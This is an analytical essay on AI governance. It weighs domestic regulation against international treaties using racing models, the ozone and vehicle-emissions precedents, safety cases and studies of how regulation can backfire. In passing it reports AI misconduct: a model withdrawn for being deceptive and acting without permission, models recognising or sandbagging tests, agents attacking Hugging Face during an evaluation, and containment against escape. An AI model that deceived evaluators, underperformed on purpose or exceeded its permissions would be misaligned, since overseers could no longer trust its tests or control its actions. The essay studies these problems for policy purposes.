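Without the rival, the cap on monthly risk would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With the rival racing, the cap raises the total chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. The rival has no cap, so it draws almost level, and at one point it could overtake within six weeks if the leader stopped. Two countries then have extremely powerful AI instead of one, and the second has learned much less about making it safe. The cap makes the leader's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it makes the rival's AI more than three times as likely to cause one.

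Moving computing power from customers to safety research avoids this problem because it does not slow the leader. Limiting capability research to 5% does slow the leader, but it spreads the delay over the whole period instead of concentrating it at the end. This limit also requires a lot of safety research. If safety gets only its usual 5%, the best fixed limit on capability research leaves a total risk of 57% rather than 41%.

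That limit is 2.5% of computing power. If the leading country's companies could coordinate and had no foreign rival, they would choose 0.06%. With a rival, choosing that level would let it overtake them in less than 14 months. A regulator who ignores foreign competition could therefore choose a rule that is about 40 times too strict.

These results raise a problem for requiring safety cases. The requirement would probably hold developers back most when AI is most dangerous, which is when slowing down unilaterally does the most harm in Gan's model. A country that required safety cases without an international agreement might need to demand a lot of safety work early, so that its developers would not have to stop for long later.

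These results depend on the assumption that the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless. If it cannot, and both countries continue to the end, the total risk is 99% with no rules, and none of the rules in the table brings it below 86%. The risk then depends most on how much the rival learns about safety. Under one combination of limits, the risk is 90% if the rival learns at its usual speed, 51% if it learns as fast as the leader normally does, and 35% if it keeps its usual speed but also adopts half of what the leader discovers. A country could then reduce the risk substantially by publishing safety research that its rival can use, even without a treaty on development.

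In the model, a treaty makes little difference to the risk if the pause is short. If both countries pause for a year and do safety research, the risk is 27%, compared with 29% if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps more by letting the countries pause for longer. After 12 months, a leader that has paused alone is about to lose its lead. Two countries that keep an agreement can continue, and the risk falls to 7% after two years and 2.3% after three. But if the danger does not end when the first country finishes, the risk after a two-year joint pause is still 79%.

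Domestic rules can also let the leader pause for longer. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which the rival learns from the leader, for example through better security at AI companies, would let the leader pause alone for about 15 months instead of 12. The risk after the longest possible pause would fall from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, as stricter export controls might do, would extend the pause to about 13 months and lower the risk to 24%. He does not account for the cost of these measures or examine whether they would work.

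Both measures would also give the leader more time to respond if the rival broke a treaty, which would make the treaty easier to enforce. But they may not make one easier to negotiate, because a government that has spent years trying to get around export controls may not believe that the country imposing them wants a fair agreement. If that government learns to make its own chips in the meantime, it also has less to lose by breaking the agreement.

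Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. An American law could restore such a commitment by imposing it on every company in the country, but nobody can impose one on both the United States and China. Carlsmith points out that the world has no equivalent of a national government, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable.

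### When would a rival hold back too?

In Gan's analysis, the rival races whatever the leader does, but a real government might respond to what it sees the leader doing. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A government that expects its rival to hold back may want to do the same, depending on how much it objects to sharing the future with the rival.

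Suppose a government values a world it leads at 1 and extinction at 0. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value the government places on a world the two countries share. Holding back is therefore better if the government values that shared world at more than about 0.56.

A government that values a world led by its rival at 0.5 might value the shared world at 0.75, halfway between that and 1. Holding back is then worth about 0.68, so the government will restrain its companies as long as it believes the other side is doing the same. Visible, well-enforced laws in both countries might be enough to maintain that belief without a treaty.

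A government might think that a world led by its rival would be no better than extinction. The halfway value is then 0.5 and holding back is worth only 0.45, so the government rushes even if it is certain that the rival won't. If both governments think this way and each is equally likely to build first, a race is worth 0.25 to each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so domestic laws would not last long without an enforceable treaty.

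Doubt about the danger has a similar effect. If the more relaxed government put the risk at only 5% for building first and 1% for neither side rushing, rushing would be worth 0.95 to it and holding back 0.74. Evidence about the risk might change its mind, but reassurance about the rival would not.

Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second project adds its own chance of extinction to that of the first. A country may then do better to hold back even while its rival rushes. It would have good reason to regulate its companies without waiting for other countries.

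### Which should come first?

People who want both treaties and domestic regulation disagree about which should come first. Ron Bodkin, a technology entrepreneur, would start with domestic laws that require safety cases, beginning with the largest companies and becoming stricter as AI becomes more dangerous. A state such as California could go first, provided that Congress does not override state law, and other countries could follow before anyone negotiates a global agreement. He thinks it is easier to coordinate around an existing rule than around a ban on hardware or research whose boundaries nobody can define. Safety cases would also give companies a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

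Bodkin is not very worried about Chinese competition because he thinks American companies drive the race and much of China's progress follows from their investments. Krueger worries more about competition in general, so he wants an international stop before strict national rules.

Gan's model gives some support to both Bodkin and Krueger. In the model, the rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, which is close to Bodkin's picture of China. But this does not make it safe for the leader to slow down alone, because learning from the leader lets the rival draw almost level when the leader stops for its final safety checks. Krueger is therefore right to worry about rules that cause long delays late in development.

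The same model suggests that many rules don't have to wait for a treaty. A government can require more safety research and better security without giving up much of its lead, and audits and incident reports should not slow developers much. The government could also pass the strictest rules now and have them take effect only when a rival adopts similar ones. This would protect the country from being the only one to act, but would not guarantee that any other country would act. The EU took a similar approach to climate policy. It promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020, and offered to make the cut 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It judged that they hadn't, and never adopted the higher target.

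Domestic laws have already given treaty drafters a way to decide which models to cover, based on the amount of computation used in training. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and that a California bill, which the governor vetoed, would initially have covered models above 10^26. Treaty proposals usually set the threshold lower. The lowest they found is 10^21, one ten-thousandth of the EU's. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a threshold and could order developers to pause. Countries that already had competent institutes would find such a treaty much easier to carry out.

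### The ozone precedent

The best-known example of domestic rules leading to a successful treaty concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans the next year. In 1978 the US government banned nearly all of them, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps.

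Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and CFCs were easier to replace there than in other products because manufacturers could switch to other propellants, which were often cheaper, or to simple pumps. World production of CFCs fell for a few years, but rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew. When governments began to negotiate, the United States and its allies wanted everyone to ban CFC spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, and its companies had plenty of unused capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it already did at home. They could agree only on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which contained no limits on CFCs.

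American CFC producers had resisted further regulation, but in 1986 their trade association supported international limits. Environmentalists had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which now had a deadline for deciding on new domestic rules. The companies did not want to face strict rules that their foreign competitors escaped. DuPont, the largest producer, also expected to be able to sell substitutes. These would cost more than CFCs, so customers would not buy many unless governments restricted CFCs.

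In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. A country that refused to join would therefore lose customers and suppliers. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country eventually joined, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls.

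This history supports Bodkin's order. State and national rules came first and led some companies to look for alternatives, and the threat of more rules at home led the industry to support a treaty. But the 1978 ban did not stop world production from growing, and national bans alone seem unlikely to have brought in China and India.

The Montreal Protocol continued to depend on domestic enforcement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. Researchers used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, where foam makers were using the gas illegally. Officials in these provinces had concealed other pollution. The central government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The treaty gave other countries a reason to complain,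 but they relied on Chinese officials to shut down the factories.

CFC regulation differs from AI regulation in several ways, most importantly in how much a country could achieve alone. In 1988 the EPA estimated that halving CFC use would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits to Americans at about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined in. By these estimates, acting first was well worth the cost even if no other country followed. With advanced AI, some kinds of unilateral restraint could increase the danger, as Gan's risk cap does.

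Another difference is that CFCs had good substitutes. Refrigerators work well with other gases, and DuPont could profit from the change. Companies would switch to safe AI if it were as capable and cost about the same, but nobody can yet offer that for systems much more capable than people. Cheating on an AI treaty could also bring larger gains and do more harm. A country that cheated on CFCs gained very little, and the ozone layer could survive a few years of illegal CFC use in foam. A country that secretly built superintelligence might gain control of the future, and a single violation might be fatal.

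The trade measures on CFCs have a closer parallel in AI. A fairly small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and even fewer companies make advanced AI chips. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify each country's AI regulation. Certified countries could then refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries, or to buy products made with those countries' AI. This would give governments a reason to pass good domestic laws without anyone having to supervise every company from abroad. It would work much less well against a country that can make its own chips and has a large home market, as China may before long.

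### Problems that don't need a treaty

For fraud, discrimination and most questions of liability, national rules may be enough. If a bank in Ohio uses a biased model to reject loan applications, American courts can deal with it whether or not China has a similar law. Criminals who use AI to defraud people in other countries are harder to catch, but police already cooperate across borders under other agreements, and a treaty on AI development would not help the police much. In these areas the benefit of domestic regulation hardly depends on a treaty, so by the cross-partial test the two are neither complements nor substitutes.

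National rules can also spread without a treaty, because companies that want to sell in a large market have to follow its laws and may find it simplest to follow them everywhere. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, call this the Brussels effect and regard it as a burden on American companies. They also note that some companies have responded by withholding models from Europe. Withholding a model protects Europeans from a faulty product, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a model that is dangerous wherever its developer trains it.

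McBride and Thierer oppose binding treaties altogether. They argue that countries break their promises when their security is at stake, and that nobody agrees on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. They also expect that if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would use the time to catch up. Their argument is strongest against broad treaties about values, such as the Council of Europe's. Americans and Chinese would not need to agree about fairness or free speech to limit the size of training runs. Such a limit would require inspections, though, and McBride and Thierer think companies and governments are very unlikely to allow inspectors enough access.

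A treaty could also lock in bad rules. Governments know little about how advanced AI will work, and a treaty between many countries is much harder to amend than an ordinary law. If negotiators had set a computing-power threshold based on the models of 2023, better algorithms would already have made it too lenient, and any one member might have been able to block a lower one. Separate national rules let countries try different approaches and copy the ones that work.

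The Montreal Protocol partly solved this problem. A two-thirds majority of its members can speed up the phase-out of any substance the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all members without new ratification. One similar proposal for an AI treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, would have members meet at least once a year to review the threshold for training runs, but some researchers think thresholds may need revising every couple of months. National agencies could probably work at that speed, but it is harder to imagine the United States or China letting other countries decide by vote what its companies may build.

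## Do regulation and safety research strengthen each other?

Better research makes many safety rules more useful, because a requirement to test AI does little without good tests. Whether rules lead to better research is less certain. A strict requirement might push companies to pay for work they would otherwise neglect, or keep their safety staff busy with paperwork.

### Writing research into the rules

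In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says companies don't have to follow the code if they can show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules on systemic risk have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

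The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) leaves many technical choices open. Signatories accept that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. An appendix applies this standard to elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking test at the first attempt might pass with more time, better software tools or some extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' elicitation methods. Some of the reported methods are quite simple, such as relaxing the limit on how much text a model can produce in a cyber test, or giving it five attempts at a task.

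Under this wording, research can raise the legal standard without a new vote. If a university finds a better way to reveal a model's hidden abilities, every signatory may soon have to use it, so the discovery does more good than it would if companies could ignore it. By the cross-partial test, the EU's rules and research on elicitation are complements.

But a duty to use the best available method doesn't guarantee that the method is good enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what a developer's plan might look like under the code and California's 2025 law on frontier AI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, says it does not believe the example is state of the art.

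The rules also need a way to decide which models they cover. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned, in a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, which only a handful of models exceeded when the Act passed, might soon stop working as intended.

OpenAI met a similar problem when it tried to find a better measure. On 30 November 2026 it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity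 is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code, so a regulator would struggle to fine a company on that basis.

### What tests can't establish

It is much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Those tests were useful, but OpenAI would have learned much less from a pass than it did from the failure.

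Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of cases. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still see up to 3,000 failures in that time. To get the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, they would know little about a disaster that happens only in circumstances they didn't think to test.

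The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models can sometimes recognise a test. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and set levels at which they would stop. A capable model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

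The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied how easily testers can detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers from the institute and elsewhere prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Examining only the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training each model on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

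A regulator could therefore require companies to give each model a little extra training before dangerous-capability tests, and use the better score. It may then be able to learn what a model can do without knowing whether the model was sandbagging. In this case, research could turn directly into a rule. But the extra training would not show how the model would tend to use its abilities, and it might not work on a model that had learned to resist it.

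The British institute and the EU's AI Office, which supervises the Act's rules on general-purpose models, have different strengths. The institute has some of the best testers in any government, but it needs companies' agreement to examine their models and can't stop a release. The AI Office can demand information and access, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The institute's expertise would make those powers more useful, and its findings would have more effect if a regulator could act on them.

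### From tests to safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to provide evidence, such as test results, and explain why it supports the conclusion. An assessor can then look for the weakest step in the argument. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

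On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for its results. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

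An engineer assessing a reactor can usually start from known physics and the failure rates of familiar parts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of what a large model will do after more training. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's proposal, because a government that required safety cases to the nuclear industry's standard today would in effect ban the most advanced AI until the science improved. Carlsmith might accept that, but it would surprise a legislator who voted for safety cases as a moderate alternative to a pause.

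OpenAI's guidelines show what a developer can offer in the meantime. They cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not later deployment. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report, and the team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff don't respond in time to a serious alert during training, the run pauses automatically.

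The dissenting report addresses a well-known weakness of safety cases. Preparing one can make people look for dangers, but it can also make them look for arguments that there aren't any. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave called "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his official review in 2009. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they missed the hazard that led to the fire.

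By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which it says slows its releases. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on keeping models in sealed computer systems while it trains them. Developers can perhaps argue in a safety case that a current model couldn't escape even if it tried. That argument gets weaker as models get better at finding security gaps, and it doesn't help much once a company releases the model. Developers will eventually need evidence about the model itself, which alignment research is supposed to provide.

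### Would rules create demand for research?

Bodkin thinks that requiring safety cases would push companies to produce evidence that their models are safe. If a company can't release a model, or eventually even train it, without showing real progress on alignment, alignment research becomes part of making the product. If a model would earn $1 billion a month, research that completes its safety case three months sooner is worth $3 billion to the company. Without the rule, the same research is worth only what it adds to sales or saves by preventing accidents, which could be far less.

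If the assessor can't tell a sound safety case from a merely impressive one, the company can get its $3 billion more cheaply by hiring good writers than by funding good research. It might also present benchmarks that mostly measure general capability as evidence of safety. So governments that want Bodkin's incentive to work probably need to fund some research themselves, to give assessors independent ways to check companies' claims.

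Audits could create a similar demand. Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and an auditor who has to sign a report has good reason to want tests that will stand up to criticism. But if auditors confirm only that a company followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass easily, and the audit requires no new science. Financial auditors can check more than that because accountants have spent more than a century agreeing on what proper accounts look like. AI auditors have few comparable standards so far. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has argued that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

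Some developers also say they want binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety requirements and its support for state laws until Congress acts. In its proposal of 30 November, OpenAI gives a commercial reason. The company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and says the pause put it at a disadvantage, so it wants common standards that let developers be careful without falling behind. OpenAI has an obvious interest in shaping the rules it asks for, but the coordination problem it describes is real and is the kind Carlsmith wants states to solve.

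### How it worked with cars

American car makers knew by the 1950s that exhaust fumes caused smog in Los Angeles. They did some joint research on controlling exhaust, but in 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had conspired to delay the technology by agreeing not to compete in developing or installing it. Each company had reason to fear that if one fitted a working device, regulators would require it on every car. The companies settled the case without admitting guilt.

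The car makers had already shown that they could move faster when they faced outside competition. California had passed a law requiring exhaust controls once the state had approved at least two devices. The car makers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, and the car makers soon found that they could equip their 1966 models.

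The Clean Air Act of 1970 was much more ambitious. It required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Car makers could not yet meet these standards in mass production, and faced fines of up to $10,000 for each car that failed. The EPA could postpone the deadlines by one year.

The companies asked for the extra year. The EPA refused in 1972, but a court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it agreed to the delay while setting weaker interim standards for 1975. These were still strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into less harmful gases. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the EPA also had to make petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 standards without a catalyst, which made it harder for the Detroit carmakers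 to claim that those standards were impossible to meet.

The oil crisis and worries about the converters' own emissions were reasons for further delays. In 1977 Congress postponed the full hydrocarbon standard to 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard to 1981. It also weakened the 1981 limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0, and the original limit did not become the national standard until the mid-1990s. By 1981 most new cars had three-way catalysts, which reduce all three pollutants. The EPA says new cars today emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did.

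This is fairly strong evidence for Bodkin's view. The car makers had little reason to solve the problem until the law gave them one, and then they solved most of it within about a decade. The law worked even though no company met the original timetable in full. But it probably would have worked less well if the technology had been less developed. Chemists had been working on exhaust catalysts since the 1950s, so engineers mainly had to make them durable and cheap enough for millions of cars, whereas alignment researchers may still be missing some of the ideas they need.

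It was also easy to specify what the companies had to achieve, because a laboratory could put a car on rollers, collect its exhaust and weigh the pollutants. Without these measurements, Congress could not have written the standards in grams per mile, and car makers could more easily have argued that they already complied. For AI, researchers have to do much of the research that a strict rule would need before regulators can write one this definite.

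Even good measurements can fail if the product recognises the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected official tests and turned up the emissions controls. On the road, some of the American cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by testing cars on the road with portable equipment. Volkswagen gave regulators other explanations for more than a year, and confessed only after they threatened not to approve its 2016 models. Without the research, regulators might never have asked Volkswagen for an explanation, and the researchers had no power to make it give one.

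Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. The AI developer's managers could then give the regulator a false result in good faith.

### When a rule can lower safety

Rules don't always make companies put more effort into safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain in which one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. The companies agree how to share the revenue, and then each decides how much safety work to do, with the developer deciding first.

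In one of their examples, the product earns revenue equal to its level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies share the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the adapted product to reach 0.49, which is below its current safety level. The developer knows that the adapter can't sell anything below 0.49 and will make up any shortfall, so the developer does no safety work. The adapter has to add the whole 0.49, and its profit falls to about 0.005, while the developer's rises to 0.245. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

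With equal shares, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A higher minimum can't backfire, because it forces the product above its unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple model, some weak minimum backfires whenever both companies get part of the revenue.

Regulating both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, each company adds 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25. The product is twice as safe, and both companies earn a third more than they did without regulation.

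The developer and the adapter could not achieve this just by promising each other to do more. Once the developer had added 0.5, the adapter would profit most by adding only 0.25, which would raise its profit to about 0.31 and leave the developer with 0.125. The developer would expect this and refuse to go first. A law that binds both solves the problem, which is one reason companies might sincerely ask for regulation.

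The EU's AI Act covers both general-purpose models and high-risk applications. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk applications, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were late. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer alone would still raise the product's safety to 0.75, though the developer would make less money than it would without regulation.

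Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such backfiring. In this model, published in October, one developer supplies several competing companies, and safety work mostly means collecting data to train the model to avoid accidents such as bad legal advice. Each downstream company wants a certain total amount of training data, k_m, which depends on how much accidents would cost it and how expensive data is. It adds:

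k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Here n is the developer's data. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own data.

Suppose a downstream company wants the equivalent of 100 units of safety work. If the developer's work is worth 30 units, the company adds 70, and if it is worth 60, the company adds only 40. The developer's work is a substitute for the company's, since each useful unit from the developer replaces one from the company. But more work by the developer never lowers the total, and if that work is worth 120 units, the company adds nothing and the total rises to 120. It may also cost less for one developer to do the work than for ten customers to repeat it.

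The two models give different results for weak rules because their downstream companies react differently when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' example without regulation, the downstream company adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so if the developer cuts its effort, the product gets worse and the developer loses revenue. A weak rule forces the downstream company to make up the difference, so the developer can do less without that loss. In Tsoy's model, downstream companies already make up the difference without a rule, so a minimum below their target changes nothing, while one above it increases the total.

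In practice, both reactions seem plausible. A bank may insist on a certain level of safety whatever its supplier does, while a small company with no safety staff may do little more than add a few instructions. Regulators who don't know which reaction to expect can avoid the problem by setting minimum standards for the developer too. In Tsoy's model, this doesn't reduce total safety work either, though a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market.

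Tsoy's model also shows how publicly funded research and regulation can be substitutes and still be worth combining. Suppose the law requires 150 units, and the developer's work contributes 60. Each company then has to add 90. If a government pays for public safety data that contributes another 30, each company adds only 60, and the total is still 150. The research has made compliance cheaper without making anyone safer. The government could then raise the minimum without making companies give up on AI or go out of business. The research improves safety only if the regulator raises that minimum.

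We can learn little about catastrophic risks from either model. Tsoy excludes them, and Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single quantity that either company can increase by spending money. A travel agency can teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't do much about a model that might deceive its developers. Even strict rules for downstream companies are a poor substitute for rules for the developer when the danger is of that kind.

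### Waiting for evidence

Many people who call for "evidence-based" AI policy suggest that, because good rules depend on good research, governments should wait until researchers understand the risks better. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used similar language to delay regulation.

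Evidence about AI is also unusually hard to get without regulation, because companies hold much of it and can choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues therefore think regulators' first task should be to produce evidence. They list 15 goals for this, including registering models, requiring independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should follow from scientific understanding and careful analysis, since a rule that addresses the wrong problem can be costly and do no good. They still want policymakers to act rather than wait, by encouraging testing before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws in AI systems.

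The two groups agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both want rules that generate evidence, and disclosure rules can pass now because they are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. The groups have more room to disagree about rules that restrict what companies may build. How much evidence those rules need depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

Suppose an unnecessary restriction would do society 10 units of harm, and leaving a real danger unregulated for another year would do 100. Restricting now is better if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 9%. If the two harms were equal, the chance would have to exceed 50%. So it makes little sense to demand the same standard of proof for every rule. People who think an AI catastrophe could kill everyone will want to act on much weaker evidence than people who mainly worry about losing useful products, even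 if they agree on what the evidence shows.

Waiting is also more useful when research is likely to settle the question. A few months of research could show whether chatbots give bad medical advice, but research on whether a future system would try to escape human control may remain inconclusive until somebody builds one. By then it could be too late to use the answer.

### Does compliance displace research?

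There is little direct evidence about how much safety research AI laws displace, though critics of regulation often say that paperwork takes safety researchers away from research. The closest thing to a test comes from standards that OpenAI imposed on itself.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI responded with stricter security, more monitoring and a two-week pause in some of its training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Monitoring a model added an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run it. Many training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

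Safety requirements can slow research down, but most of the delay may well have fallen on work to make models more capable, and slowing that work was partly the purpose of the requirements. OpenAI also gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work. Some of the engineers' time went into better monitoring, which is itself safety work, so not all the time spent on compliance was lost to safety.

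Laws that mostly record what companies already do should displace less safety research. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The company says its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond the legal requirements, remains the basis for how it manages serious risks. Much of the extra work in such a case is probably explaining existing practices to a new audience, which takes little time away from research but also gives companies little reason to do new research.

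*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each safety measure in a late draft of the code with what leading companies had already promised or done. This comparison offers a way to look for rules that would change more of what companies do. A rule that requires something companies already do mainly stops them from dropping it later. If few companies do it, the rule will take more of their time, and regulators should check that the time is spent learning something. A requirement to run a test that everyone knows is poor, and to describe the results at length, would take up researchers' time without teaching them anything. If the rule let a company replace the test after showing that a new one was better, the same researchers would have a reason to improve it.

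## Does progress in safety lead developers to take more risk?

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. Someone with a rope will climb a cliff they wouldn't attempt without one, so ropes save fewer lives than the number of falls they stop would suggest. Economists call this offsetting behaviour. If AI companies do the same, they will use better safety methods partly to build dangerous systems sooner.

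### Safer cars and faster drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the safety features that the US government had begun to require in new cars in the 1960s, such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict what later death rates would have been without them, and found that the actual rates were no lower. He concluded that the safety benefit of the rules had been virtually completely offset. Some of his data suggested that fewer people were dying in cars but more pedestrians were, which makes sense if better-protected drivers take more risks.

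Later studies have mostly not found an effect this large. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reported in 2003 that wearing seat belts reduced total road deaths in the United States, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing them made people drive carelessly. Drivers do seem to take more risks with anti-lock brakes. In an experiment with Munich taxis, drivers of cabs with these brakes drove more aggressively than drivers of cabs without them, and the two groups had about as many accidents. This difference may arise because a driver can feel better brakes every day but notices a padded dashboard only in a crash. AI companies would notice a better safety method, so the brakes may be the closer comparison.

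The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a tool from the British research organisation GovAI, examines whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always make AI safer. In its example, every company knows of a method that can align many AI systems, but not all, with a fairly small loss of performance. A company that had been holding back a dangerous model might then release it, or move on to a stronger one that the method can't make safe. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post introducing the tool, technical safety research alone may not be enough.

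Some of this behaviour is reasonable. For example, OpenAI tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack partly so that delayed training and testing could continue. But a company that takes more risk, like a speeding driver, also endangers other people.

### Why competing companies speed up

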